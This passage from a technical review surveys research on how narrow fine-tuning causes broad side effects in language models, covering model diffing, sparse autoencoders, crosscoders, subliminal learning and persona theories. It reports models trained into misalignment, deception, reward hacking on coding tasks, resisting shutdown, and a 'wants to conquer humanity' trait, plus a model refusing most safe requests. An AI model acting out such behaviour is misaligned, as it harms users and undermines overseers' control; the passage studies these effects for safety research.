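To measure how useful this information was, the researchers gave it to an automated investigator, GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. Another model scored its answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant GPT-5 had found the broad topic, and higher scores required specific details.

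| Investigator | Questions it could ask | Scored at least 2 | Scored at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The investigator without the differences still saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. It did well mainly on the guessing-game models, which openly reveal the game.

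### Does the output depend on the trace?

A readable trace shows that the activations changed, but the model's later layers might not use the change. Steering doesn't show whether they do, because it adds to a shift that the fine-tuned model already has, and a direction can have a large effect when amplified but hardly any at its normal strength.

Minder and colleagues therefore also removed the trace. They replaced the fine-tuned activation $h^{\text{tuned}}$ with

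$$\tilde h = h^{\text{tuned}} + \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\big(h^{\text{orig}} - h^{\text{tuned}}\big),$$

which restores the original value along $\bar\delta$ and keeps the rest of what fine-tuning changed. They did this in three small models trained on false facts. On the training documents, the loss rose in all three, so the models had been using the trace to predict that text. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so there the trace had been making predictions worse. In the Gemma model it rose slightly, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

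Minder and colleagues made those other directions as a control, by taking differences between pairs of activations that the original model produced on chat data. Purely random directions would have been too weak a control, because the later layers may barely use them.

The drop in loss on web text is good evidence of a collateral shift in two models, but an average loss can't identify which answers changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked at the output more directly. For each position in a general text, they compared the two models' scores for every possible next token:

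$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{orig}}(x).$$

They then counted how often each token $v$ was among those with the largest increases. In a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, the most frequent tokens fell into several groups, including one about baking, in English and Chinese, and one about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents, so both the format and the facts had affected the model.

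The scores are part of the model's output, but a higher score may not change what a user sees. If the score for "cake" rises by 2.3, the word's probability grows about tenfold, but if it started at one in a million, the word will still rarely appear.

No experiment on rule-teaching data has yet removed a trace at its normal strength and measured a behaviour outside the rule. The model that refused 74% of safe requests after training on political refusals would be a good candidate. If removing the trace lowered that rate much more than removing comparable directions did, the trace would be part of the cause.

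### Mixing in ordinary data

The trace may be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding even 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the trace substantially, and after adding 40,000, the investigator's average score never exceeded 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well, which could explain part of the drop. The added text reduced learning much less in the other two models.

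Later studies found that mixing in unrelated data was less effective at hiding what a model had learned. Kocher and colleagues still found relevant tokens in the output scores when there were two ordinary documents for every fine-tuning document. At every ratio, they found more of these tokens using output scores than using activation differences. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) compared models that showed a trained habit about equally often, using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When half the data was unrelated, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four.

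Mixing rule-teaching data with other data can prevent one tool from detecting the trace of fine-tuning without removing that trace. A developer who dilutes the data this way and then finds no activation difference should still test the model's behaviour.

### Comparing concepts with a sparse autoencoder

An average activation difference can blend several changes into one. A sparse autoencoder, the tool used in the study of refusals in Llama-3.2-3B, can separate them into components, each with its own direction. Researchers apply the same autoencoder to the model before and after training, then calculate how much each component's average strength changed.

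In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million components on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using some of the model's pretraining data. They then gave 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers to the original model and to versions trained on bad advice or insecure code. They kept the 1,000 components that had strengthened most on average, steered with each, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

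The most effective feature, which they named the "toxic persona", activates most strongly in pretraining text on quotes from morally questionable characters. It also activates on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened kinds of character the model had already learned in pretraining.

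Strengthening the toxic persona component made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its average increase also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, though this test wasn't fully independent because nine of the misaligned models had been used to rank the components. The toxic persona component increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm components did increase factual errors.

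The toxic persona component could reveal a change before the behavioural test did. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the misalignment score rose above zero only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The component was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero for broad misalignment but had become more deceptive.

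Wang and colleagues describe their setting as relatively easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and compared models separated by only a short period of training. When they ranked components using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm components still ranked in the top 100. But they had no way to tell which of the 100 mattered without knowing the behaviour in advance.

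### Large shifts can have little effect

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. It compared a model trained on harmful advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, which excludes changes caused by the subject matter. Even so, most of the 200 components with the largest shifts in either direction had no apparent connection to alignment. Many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens.

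Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 candidate components per model by reading descriptions of what the components respond to. Strengthening them produced misalignment in about 20% of cases, and the size of a component's shift didn't predict its effect. In three models, they also steered with random components from the same most-shifted group as a control. The chosen components produced average misalignment rates of 2.2% to 4.6% in those models, compared with 0.2% or less for the random ones.

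A developer who ranked components by how much they shifted would therefore get a list of mostly harmless ones. Steering narrows the list, but it can also exaggerate a component's effect. Steering one component in Gemma 3 27B raised misalignment to 62%, while fine-tuning on harmful advice never raised it above 35% in any of the models.

Suppressing a component is a closer test of what fine-tuning did than using it to produce misalignment. Suppressing one component in Gemma 2 9B reduced misalignment in its misaligned versions to about 1%. But suppressing the components that best produced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it across medical, legal and security advice. A component that can cause a behaviour may not be its main cause in a particular model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds that removing several directions at once needs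 a control that removes the same number of random directions, because the directions for different concepts overlap.

### Crosscoders

An autoencoder trained on the original model may have no component for a concept that appears only after fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns one set of concepts for both models together. Each concept $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ on a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

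$$h^{\text{orig}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{orig}} + b^{\text{orig}}, \qquad h^{\text{tuned}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

If $d_j^{\text{orig}}$ has a length near zero and $d_j^{\text{tuned}}$ doesn't, the concept looks new, but the original model may already have it. In an earlier paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that a standard crosscoder marked 3,176 concepts as exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, though many were also present in the base version. This type of crosscoder penalises long directions, so it can shrink a direction to zero when the concept is merely weaker in the base model. It can also represent the same concept in the base model through a different combination of components. Keeping a fixed number of the strongest components, instead of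 penalising length, largely solved both problems.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) attributes this to the training objective, which rewards shared concepts because they reduce the error in both models. For example, if leaving out a shared concept of strength 5 adds 25 to the squared error in each model, it adds 50 in total. Leaving out a change of strength 1 in the fine-tuned model adds only 1. A crosscoder that can use only a few concepts at a time will represent the shared concept instead of the small change, even if the small change is what alters the model's behaviour.

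Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a second loss for errors in predicting the difference between the models:

$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}) - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{orig}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert_2^2.$$

Each $W$ contains one model's directions. In the example, the shared concept cancels out of the difference, leaving the small change. Kassem and colleagues reserved 80% of the components, $z_\Delta$, for such changes, and the zero prevents the shared 20% from explaining them. They also had each model answer general prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers, which makes differences due to fine-tuning easier to detect.

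Delta-Crosscoder found a component that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested, while other crosscoders did so in four to six. Strengthening the baking component in the original model made it endorse a false oven temperature that it had previously rejected. A separate grader could identify the training objective from Delta-Crosscoder's results about as well as from activation differences, except for the cat-loving model, where activation differences worked better.

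In the models trained on harmful advice, the method also found a component for refusals. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless questions, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones. Training on bad financial advice may therefore also change how a model refuses, although steering alone can't establish this.

Kassem and colleagues checked for false discoveries by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every reserved component scored between 0.492 and 0.506, on a scale where 0.5 means that a concept is equally strong in both copies. A harder test would compare the original model with one fine-tuned on neutral data, since a change that any fine-tuning would cause could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the specific lesson.

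### Are narrowly trained models good stand-ins?

Most of these studies used models that researchers had deliberately trained on one thing. Cloud and Slocum warn against generalising from such models to ordinary post-training in *Narrow finetuning is different* (2025). When the data is narrow, the loss does not cover most of the model's behaviour, and the model may overuse concepts from the training subject. They also suspect that what the model learns this way is more fragile. But they note that customers of AI companies do fine-tune models narrowly, and that post-training is itself probably much narrower than pretraining.

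How much the objection matters for rule-teaching data depends on how a developer uses the data. These studies closely resemble fine-tuning a finished model only on refusals, but not adding the same refusals to a large and varied post-training mixture.

Some evidence supports the objection. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace after ordinary chat training. The trace of narrow fine-tuning was still readable when they compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training, even though that comparison also included everything chat training had changed. Szablewski and colleagues built habits such as a preference for Italian food into one stage of a model's original post-training. These models were usually among the hardest to read with activation oracles and steering, even though they showed the habits about as often as the others. Models trained to imitate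 another model's answers were also hard to read. On average, the oracle identified the habit in these models 16% of the time, compared with 41% in directly trained models.

These results are about how easily a change can be read, not whether it happens. Tülu 3's accidental habits came from a broad training mixture, and the improved crosscoder found interpretable changes after ordinary chat training, including several concepts related to refusal.

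Narrow training doesn't always leave a trace that can be detected on unrelated text. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, taught Llama-3.1-8B biased medical rules, such as choosing a lower dose when the patient is Asian. The training data included 1,500 cases with the relevant trait and 500 without it, for which the correct answer stayed the same. The models learned the rules, but activation differences on unrelated text revealed almost nothing about them, even when no ordinary data was mixed into the training. One possible reason is that representing the bias all the time would have hurt predictions on the 500 cases without the trait. Much rule-teaching data has this contrastive form, including the paired pension claims, so finding nothing on unrelated text would be weak evidence that nothing else had changed.

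## Why does training often settle on a broad change instead of a narrow one?

A model trained only on bad medical advice can fit that data by giving bad advice about medicine alone or about everything. The training loss can be equally low either way, because it covers only the medical answers. Training seems to settle on the broad change partly because questions on different subjects share much of their internal representation, so a change that affects all of them can be smaller than one confined to medicine. Researchers disagree about whether such data also changes which character the model plays.

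### A narrow change can cost more

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared a narrow solution with a general one. To get the narrow one, they added a KL divergence loss, which penalises differences between two models' output probabilities. An objective of this kind is

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{orig}}(\cdot \mid x')\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)\Big],$$

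where $x'$ is a prompt outside the training subject and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero if the fine-tuned model responds to those prompts exactly as the original does.

The models could learn the narrow solution, but the broad one had a lower loss, held up better when the researchers perturbed it, and had more influence on the models' predictions for pretraining text. Soligo and colleagues use these differences to explain why training settles on the broad solution, but they devised the explanation after the effect was known. In a pre-registered survey, experts had failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

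A small linear example shows how a broad change can require a smaller change to the weights than a narrow one. The vector $x_{\text{med}} = (1, 0.5, 0)$ represents a medical question, and $x_{\text{home}} = (1, 0, 0.5)$ represents a home-repair question. The first number stands for what all requests for advice have in common, the second for the medical subject, and the third for the home-repair subject. Training adds a weight vector $w$, which raises the harmfulness of an answer by $w \cdot x$, and fitting the data requires a rise of 1 on the medical question.

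| Smallest change that | $w$ | Length of $w$ | Rise on medicine | Rise on home repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fits the medical data | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | 0.89 | 1 | 0.8 |
| also leaves home repair alone | (0.44, 1.11, −0.89) | 1.49 | 1 | 0 |

The narrow solution requires a vector 67% longer than the broad one. If it were shrunk to the same length, it would get only 60% of the way to the target, so its loss would be higher. Gradient descent on the medical question alone, starting from zero, reaches the broad solution because every step adds a multiple of $x_{\text{med}}$. This result depends on how much the medical and home-repair questions overlap. With a shared part of 0.5 and a subject part of 1, the smallest change that fits the medical question would raise the harmfulness of home-repair answers by only 0.2.

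The same reasoning may apply to the model that learned to refuse political manipulation and then refused most safe requests too.

If efficiency is the cause, a narrowly trained model should drift towards the general solution once training continues without the penalty. The explanation would be weaker if ordinary training often reached an equally low loss without changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run with clearly better alignment at a similar or lower loss, and the apparent differences shrank as they tested more questions. But changing the schedule explores only a few of the possible solutions, so a good narrow one could still exist.

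### Concepts that overlap

The superposition hypothesis offers a reason why unrelated subjects would share parts of a representation. A model needs many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The directions that add up to an activation therefore can't all be at right angles to each other. In the notation of *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026), concept $i$ has direction $f_i$ and strength $a_i$. If each direction has length 1, measuring the activation $h$ along one of them gives

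$$f_i^{\top}h = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\, f_i^{\top} f_j.$$

The second term is interference from other concepts. It is usually small because few concepts are active at once. If concepts appear independently, each in 1% of texts, a given pair appears together in only 0.01% of texts.

This protection fails if fine-tuning shifts the activations along one direction on every text. A shift of 2 along $f_i$ moves the measurement of any concept with an overlap of 0.3 by 0.6, even on texts unrelated to either concept. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes the same problem for deliberate interventions, where changing one concept also changes the influence of concepts aligned with it.

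*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) suggests that many of the overlaps reflect related meanings, rather than accidents of packing too many concepts into too little space. If so, they should produce similar side effects in different models, which accidental overlaps would not. In the spillover study by Hunter and colleagues, the best predictor of a trait's side effects was its effect in two other models, which is evidence that the overlaps reflect meaning. But drift common to all fine-tuning could account for part of that agreement.

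### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that never mentions it. In the standard experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and have it write number sequences. They filter out anything related to owls, then fine-tune another copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student then also prefers owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain this as the copying of a direction. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations by an average amount

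$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{orig}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{orig}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

where $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ a request for numbers. The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student can predict those numbers better by adopting a similar shift, and the shift also changes its answers about animals.

Blank and colleagues trained students on 10,000 samples, and the students' activations moved steadily towards $v_{\text{teacher}}$, while those of a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers barely did. Removing this direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Steering a teacher along the direction, with no instruction about animals, produced data that taught the trait. In the trained student, restoring the original value along the learned direction removed more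 than half of the effect, so this direction is the main cause but probably not the only one.

The explanation also passed a test that could have refuted it. If student models copy a direction, they should acquire only traits that steering with that direction alone can produce. Across 16 animals, subliminal learning tended to work better where steering worked better, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them either.

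This explanation doesn't fit every collateral shift. In three language models, the animal preferences transferred with low-rank adaptation but not with full fine-tuning, and only with an optimiser that scales each weight's updates separately, such as Adam. Transfer also works poorly between different models, because the traces in the numbers are specific to the model that generated them. Each example's signal is weak, which fits the observation in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that traits become easier to recover from more independently generated examples.

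A student can pick up a teacher's misalignment without training on the teacher's text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher supplied only the likelihood of each token. These students became more misaligned than students do with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. With the same teacher, changing the prompts affected how misaligned the student became, but the teacher determined where the misalignment appeared most. Developers could therefore pass on a model's other habits even if they use it only to score answers.

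### Training data as evidence about a character

A different explanation starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In the strictest version, the probability of a character $c$ changes according to Bayes' rule:

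$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c).$$

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as an honest one to answer a coding request with insecure code. Three independent examples of insecure code would bring the odds to even. Because a malicious character behaves badly on every subject, the change would extend beyond code. If the user asked for insecure code to use in a class, both characters would supply it, and the odds wouldn't change. This explains why the same code caused no broad misalignment in Betley and colleagues' control. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat training as strict Bayesian updating, but they expect training to reuse existing characters because that is a simple way to fit the data.

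Other evidence supports the claim that the characters exist before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits extracted early in pretraining still steered the finished model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether such directions are necessary for behavior to spread beyond the training data. Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, which overlapped heavily across four subjects.

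Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. But the model trained without them also stopped giving bad advice on the training subject. Removing them may have kept the model from learning to give bad advice at all, which would prevent broad misalignment regardless of why it normally develops.

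Some results in the same study fit poorly with persona selection. After training on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose. The theory predicts the reverse. The first training step on insecure code did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version. But ordinary chat data pushed it harder still, relative to the size of the step, so implied malice can't have been the main source of that push. These are low rates in a single model, but the same outcome in a larger study would be strong evidence against the theory.

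Persona selection is also an incomplete explanation. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that it doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared how models role-play characters before and after harmful fine-tuning, and proposes that the training also blurs the differences between characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that an assistant can absorb traits from human characters in third-person stories, although the stories give no direct evidence about the Assistant. Similarity between those characters and the Assistant might be enough for the traits to transfer.

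### Behaviours that earlier documents link

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created such a connection. They wrote 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated behaviours and trained a model on these documents mixed with web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone left the rates of both behaviours at or near zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the first behaviour.

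Across three characters and two models, the second behaviour then appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning but not the documents. A developer who taught only the rubber-duck style would see a harmful side effect caused by an earlier stage of training.

Fine-tuning on similar behaviours, such as loving eagles instead of owls, brought out the linked behaviour in at most 10% of answers. This is weaker evidence of a selective link than it seems, because the instructions for writing the owl documents included the detail that those who prefer other animals also prefer other trees. The documents may therefore have taught the exception directly.

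Links can also form a chain. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a second character who, like the first, discouraged friendships, but who also recommended whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then produced whisky recommendations as well, although no document combined the two. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, including a test with no further fine-tuning, in which a system prompt requested the first behaviour.

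| First behaviour | Linked behaviour | Linked behaviour after the prompt | Third behaviour after fine-tuning on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | 56% | 100% |
| Interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 47% | 71% |
| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 45% | 64% |

The chain is hard to explain if fine-tuning selects a single character, because neither character had both the first and third behaviours. The model might blend the two characters, or it might have learned to associate the behaviours independently of any character.

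Overlapping directions don't fully explain the link either. Steering the model towards the first behaviour also produced the second in up to 60% to 90% of answers. When the researchers removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector, that behaviour still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of answers. Later layers may connect the two behaviours even when their directions don't overlap.

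### Ordinary generalisation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that broad misalignment needs no special explanation. Models generalise most to inputs that resemble their training data, and the original model's activations show which inputs those are. Li and colleagues averaged the activations for the training prompts, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average:

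$$d(x) = 1 - \cos\big(h_{\text{orig}}(x),\, \bar h_{\text{train}}\big).$$

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning. The relationship is weaker for individual prompts than this correlation suggests, because the correlation compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the best-performing layer.

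In a simple linear layer, as with the refusals that Lu and colleagues studied, a training step on one input $x$ also changes the output for another input $x'$. In the linear layer, this change is proportional to $x^{\top}x'$.

Training examples can be similar in task as well as subject. Askin and colleagues crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and trained a model on each combination. Misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks with the same subject. They found the same pattern in a small model trained on artificial token sequences, where "misaligned" meant only that the model followed a second, equally valid answer rule. Spread therefore doesn't require human characters or harmful content, although either could strengthen it in real language models.

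The format of the training data also affects how broadly a model changes. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code. In one pair, the assistant either tells the user that it has "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos" or writes a function that returns that sentence. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written documents did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs made from their content did. Question-and-answer pairs written by people can also cause it. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry questions with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both versions caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more, so bad intent in the answers isn't the only cause.

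Differences in format may also explain why studies disagree about whether misalignment has one general direction. Soligo and colleagues found that different datasets led to the same direction. Li and colleagues also found strongly similar directions for medical and financial advice, with a cosine of 0.77 in one model, but the cosine between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. Advice datasets therefore seem to share a direction, but not all harmful datasets do.

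The ordinary-learning account doesn't yet explain why the starting model matters so much. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints of a model on the same insecure code, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. If distance is the right explanation, it should vary across those checkpoints in a way that matches the results.

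Minor properties of the data, such as answer length, can also distort results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, but that differences in answer length explained most of this apparent recovery. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any subject and task restored alignment. Repeating their experiment with answers of matched length would show how much of that recovery was due to length.

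### Tokens that every conversation shares

According to the piggyback hypothesis, the cause is the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's request and precede the answer. If fine-tuning ties bad behaviour to those markers, the behaviour can appear in any conversation that contains them. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the markers at test time should reduce the spread of bad behaviour to other conversations.

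Some evidence makes this plausible. Blank and colleagues transmitted a trait by steering the teacher only at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics problems with five prompt templates. Safety declined with all five, but it generally declined less with those that kept the model's chat markers. This shows that templates matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the markers, because a plain-text template can also repeat the same wording in every prompt.

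Shared markers can't fully explain the broad change. All of Li and colleagues' test prompts could use the same template, yet some led to far more harmful answers than others. The traces that Minder and colleagues found in activations also appeared on web passages with no chat template.

### Which explanations can be true together

Efficiency, overlapping concepts and ordinary generalisation are compatible explanations, and all three apply to the example of medical and home-repair questions. The two questions overlap, so learning carries over from one to the other, and preventing this takes a larger change. Shared tokens would be one source of the overlap. A character could be another, if the model represents who is speaking in a similar way across subjects.

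The distance results conflict with the stronger forms of persona selection. If training replaced the Assistant with a malicious character everywhere, distance from the training data shouldn't matter much. Li and colleagues found an average correlation with distance of −0.75 for fine-tuned models and −0.08 for models instructed to be evil in a system prompt, though the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. A more flexible theory, in which training changes the character mainly in situations similar to the training data, could also fit these results.

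A test that separates that flexible theory from ordinary generalisation would have to vary the intent implied by the training data while keeping the answers, the format and the distance from the test prompts the same. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that examples which shape a disposition will spread further than examples which only contain wrong content. Ordinary generalisation, at least as Li and colleagues measure it from the prompts, predicts no difference. For a refusal policy, one dataset could contain refusals that express care for the user and the other refusals that express contempt, with identical requests in both. But contempt also changes the wording of the refusals, so the test would also have to control for tone.

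## Can a collateral shift be predicted before training?

Researchers can forecast some side effects of fine-tuning better than chance, but most of their methods work only for behaviours that someone has already named. The two main sources of clues before training are the data itself and the original model's activations on that data or related examples.

### 6,575 datasets with surprising side effects

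Testing a forecasting method requires many datasets with known side effects, and earlier work had produced only a few dozen. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built a collection of 6,575 datasets. They wanted each dataset to cause a chosen behaviour, look like ordinary post-training data, and give a reader no reason to expect the behaviour.

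They chose eight behaviours: encouraging self-harm, suggesting drinking and driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting like someone from the nineteenth century, becoming distressed or angry when criticised, steering people towards academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

Each dataset has about 150 prompts with answers. To score one, the researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on it and asked the fine-tuned model 75 to 96 questions, most of which don't mention the behaviour. Their largest search was evolutionary and took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs. A language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets, then made small changes to the best ones to create each new generation. The researchers also trained a generator to rewrite answers from real post-training data, and used two methods from research on subliminal learning.

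A search this long can find datasets that score well only because the judge makes mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore re-scored their 9,119 candidates with a stronger judge that the search had never used. They kept a dataset only if its score was clearly above the original model's and at least three answers showed the behaviour.

One of the surviving datasets consists of casual answers about cooking and children's arithmetic. After training on it, the model told a user who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. Its score for encouraging drunk driving was 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.102 for the original model. Some of the cooking answers are very reassuring, so perhaps the model learned to reassure people about anything, but that explanation is much easier to think of after seeing the result.

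The researchers then fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on every dataset. In 72% of cases, the behaviour increased in all five. The share ranged from 55% for drunk driving to 85% for the nineteenth-century character. It was 84% for datasets whose side effect three language models had all predicted, and 53% for datasets where none of them had predicted it. The side effects that are hardest to predict therefore seem to depend more on which model is trained.

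These comparisons are with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on ordinary data. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary post-training data could pass their test for some behaviours, so part of the 72% could be the general drift that Hunter and colleagues measured. A newer version of the collection, DSSE-1.1, covers 18 behaviours and adds a requirement that a dataset's score be more than three standard deviations above the average for 40 models trained on random ordinary examples.

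### Can readers spot the side effect?

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read datasets from the first collection and choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions about 64 datasets. The table compares these with predictions from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predictor | Named the target behaviour | Named any behaviour the dataset caused |
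|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 50% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

The team originally planned to count only the target behaviour as correct. After the study, they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset twice more and found that all 64 datasets also caused at least one other behaviour. A reader who named one of those had predicted correctly, so the team adopted the broader scoring. This is fairer to the reader but makes the test much easier.

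The broader scoring overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol did. In 64 of the 82 trials where it missed the target, it answered "resisting shutdown", which 43 of the 64 datasets caused. Giving that answer every time would have scored 67%, more than the researchers did. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on their data makes the small model more willing to discuss its own shutdown, where the original often gives a stock disclaimer. If so, the change depends little on what any particular dataset teaches. Sol's 57% rate of naming the target is better evidence that it found something specific in the data. Another version, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored slightly higher than Sol under the broader scoring (88% in single trials) but named the target only 45% of the time.

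People and language models tend to miss the same side effects. The researchers' accuracy was 24 points above chance on datasets where all three language models had identified the target, but only 5 points above chance where none had.

A developer's task is harder than this because they have no list of eight possibilities. In an open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and suggested up to four side effects. Its best suggestion fully matched the target for 19% of datasets, partly matched for 37%, matched weakly for 25% and didn't match at all for 19%. In a later sample of 540 datasets, suggestions matched a behaviour 19% of the time when the dataset caused it and 7% of the time when it didn't. Reading the data helps, but a developer who relied on it would miss many side effects and investigate some that never appear.

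### Some side effects vanish on retraining

The side effects did not always repeat. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model again on each of the 540 datasets in that sample, only 66% of the datasets passed the stricter rule a second time.

The failures are less serious than they sound, because the scores from the two runs had a correlation of 0.96 and the datasets that failed tended to have weaker effects to begin with. When researchers select datasets that score above a cut-off, some will have passed by luck. Still, no method can use the data alone to predict a result that changes between two runs on the same data. It makes more sense to predict the average over several seeds, or the chance that a new run passes the cut-off.

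### Turning the problem into yes-or-no forecasts

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, created a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures.

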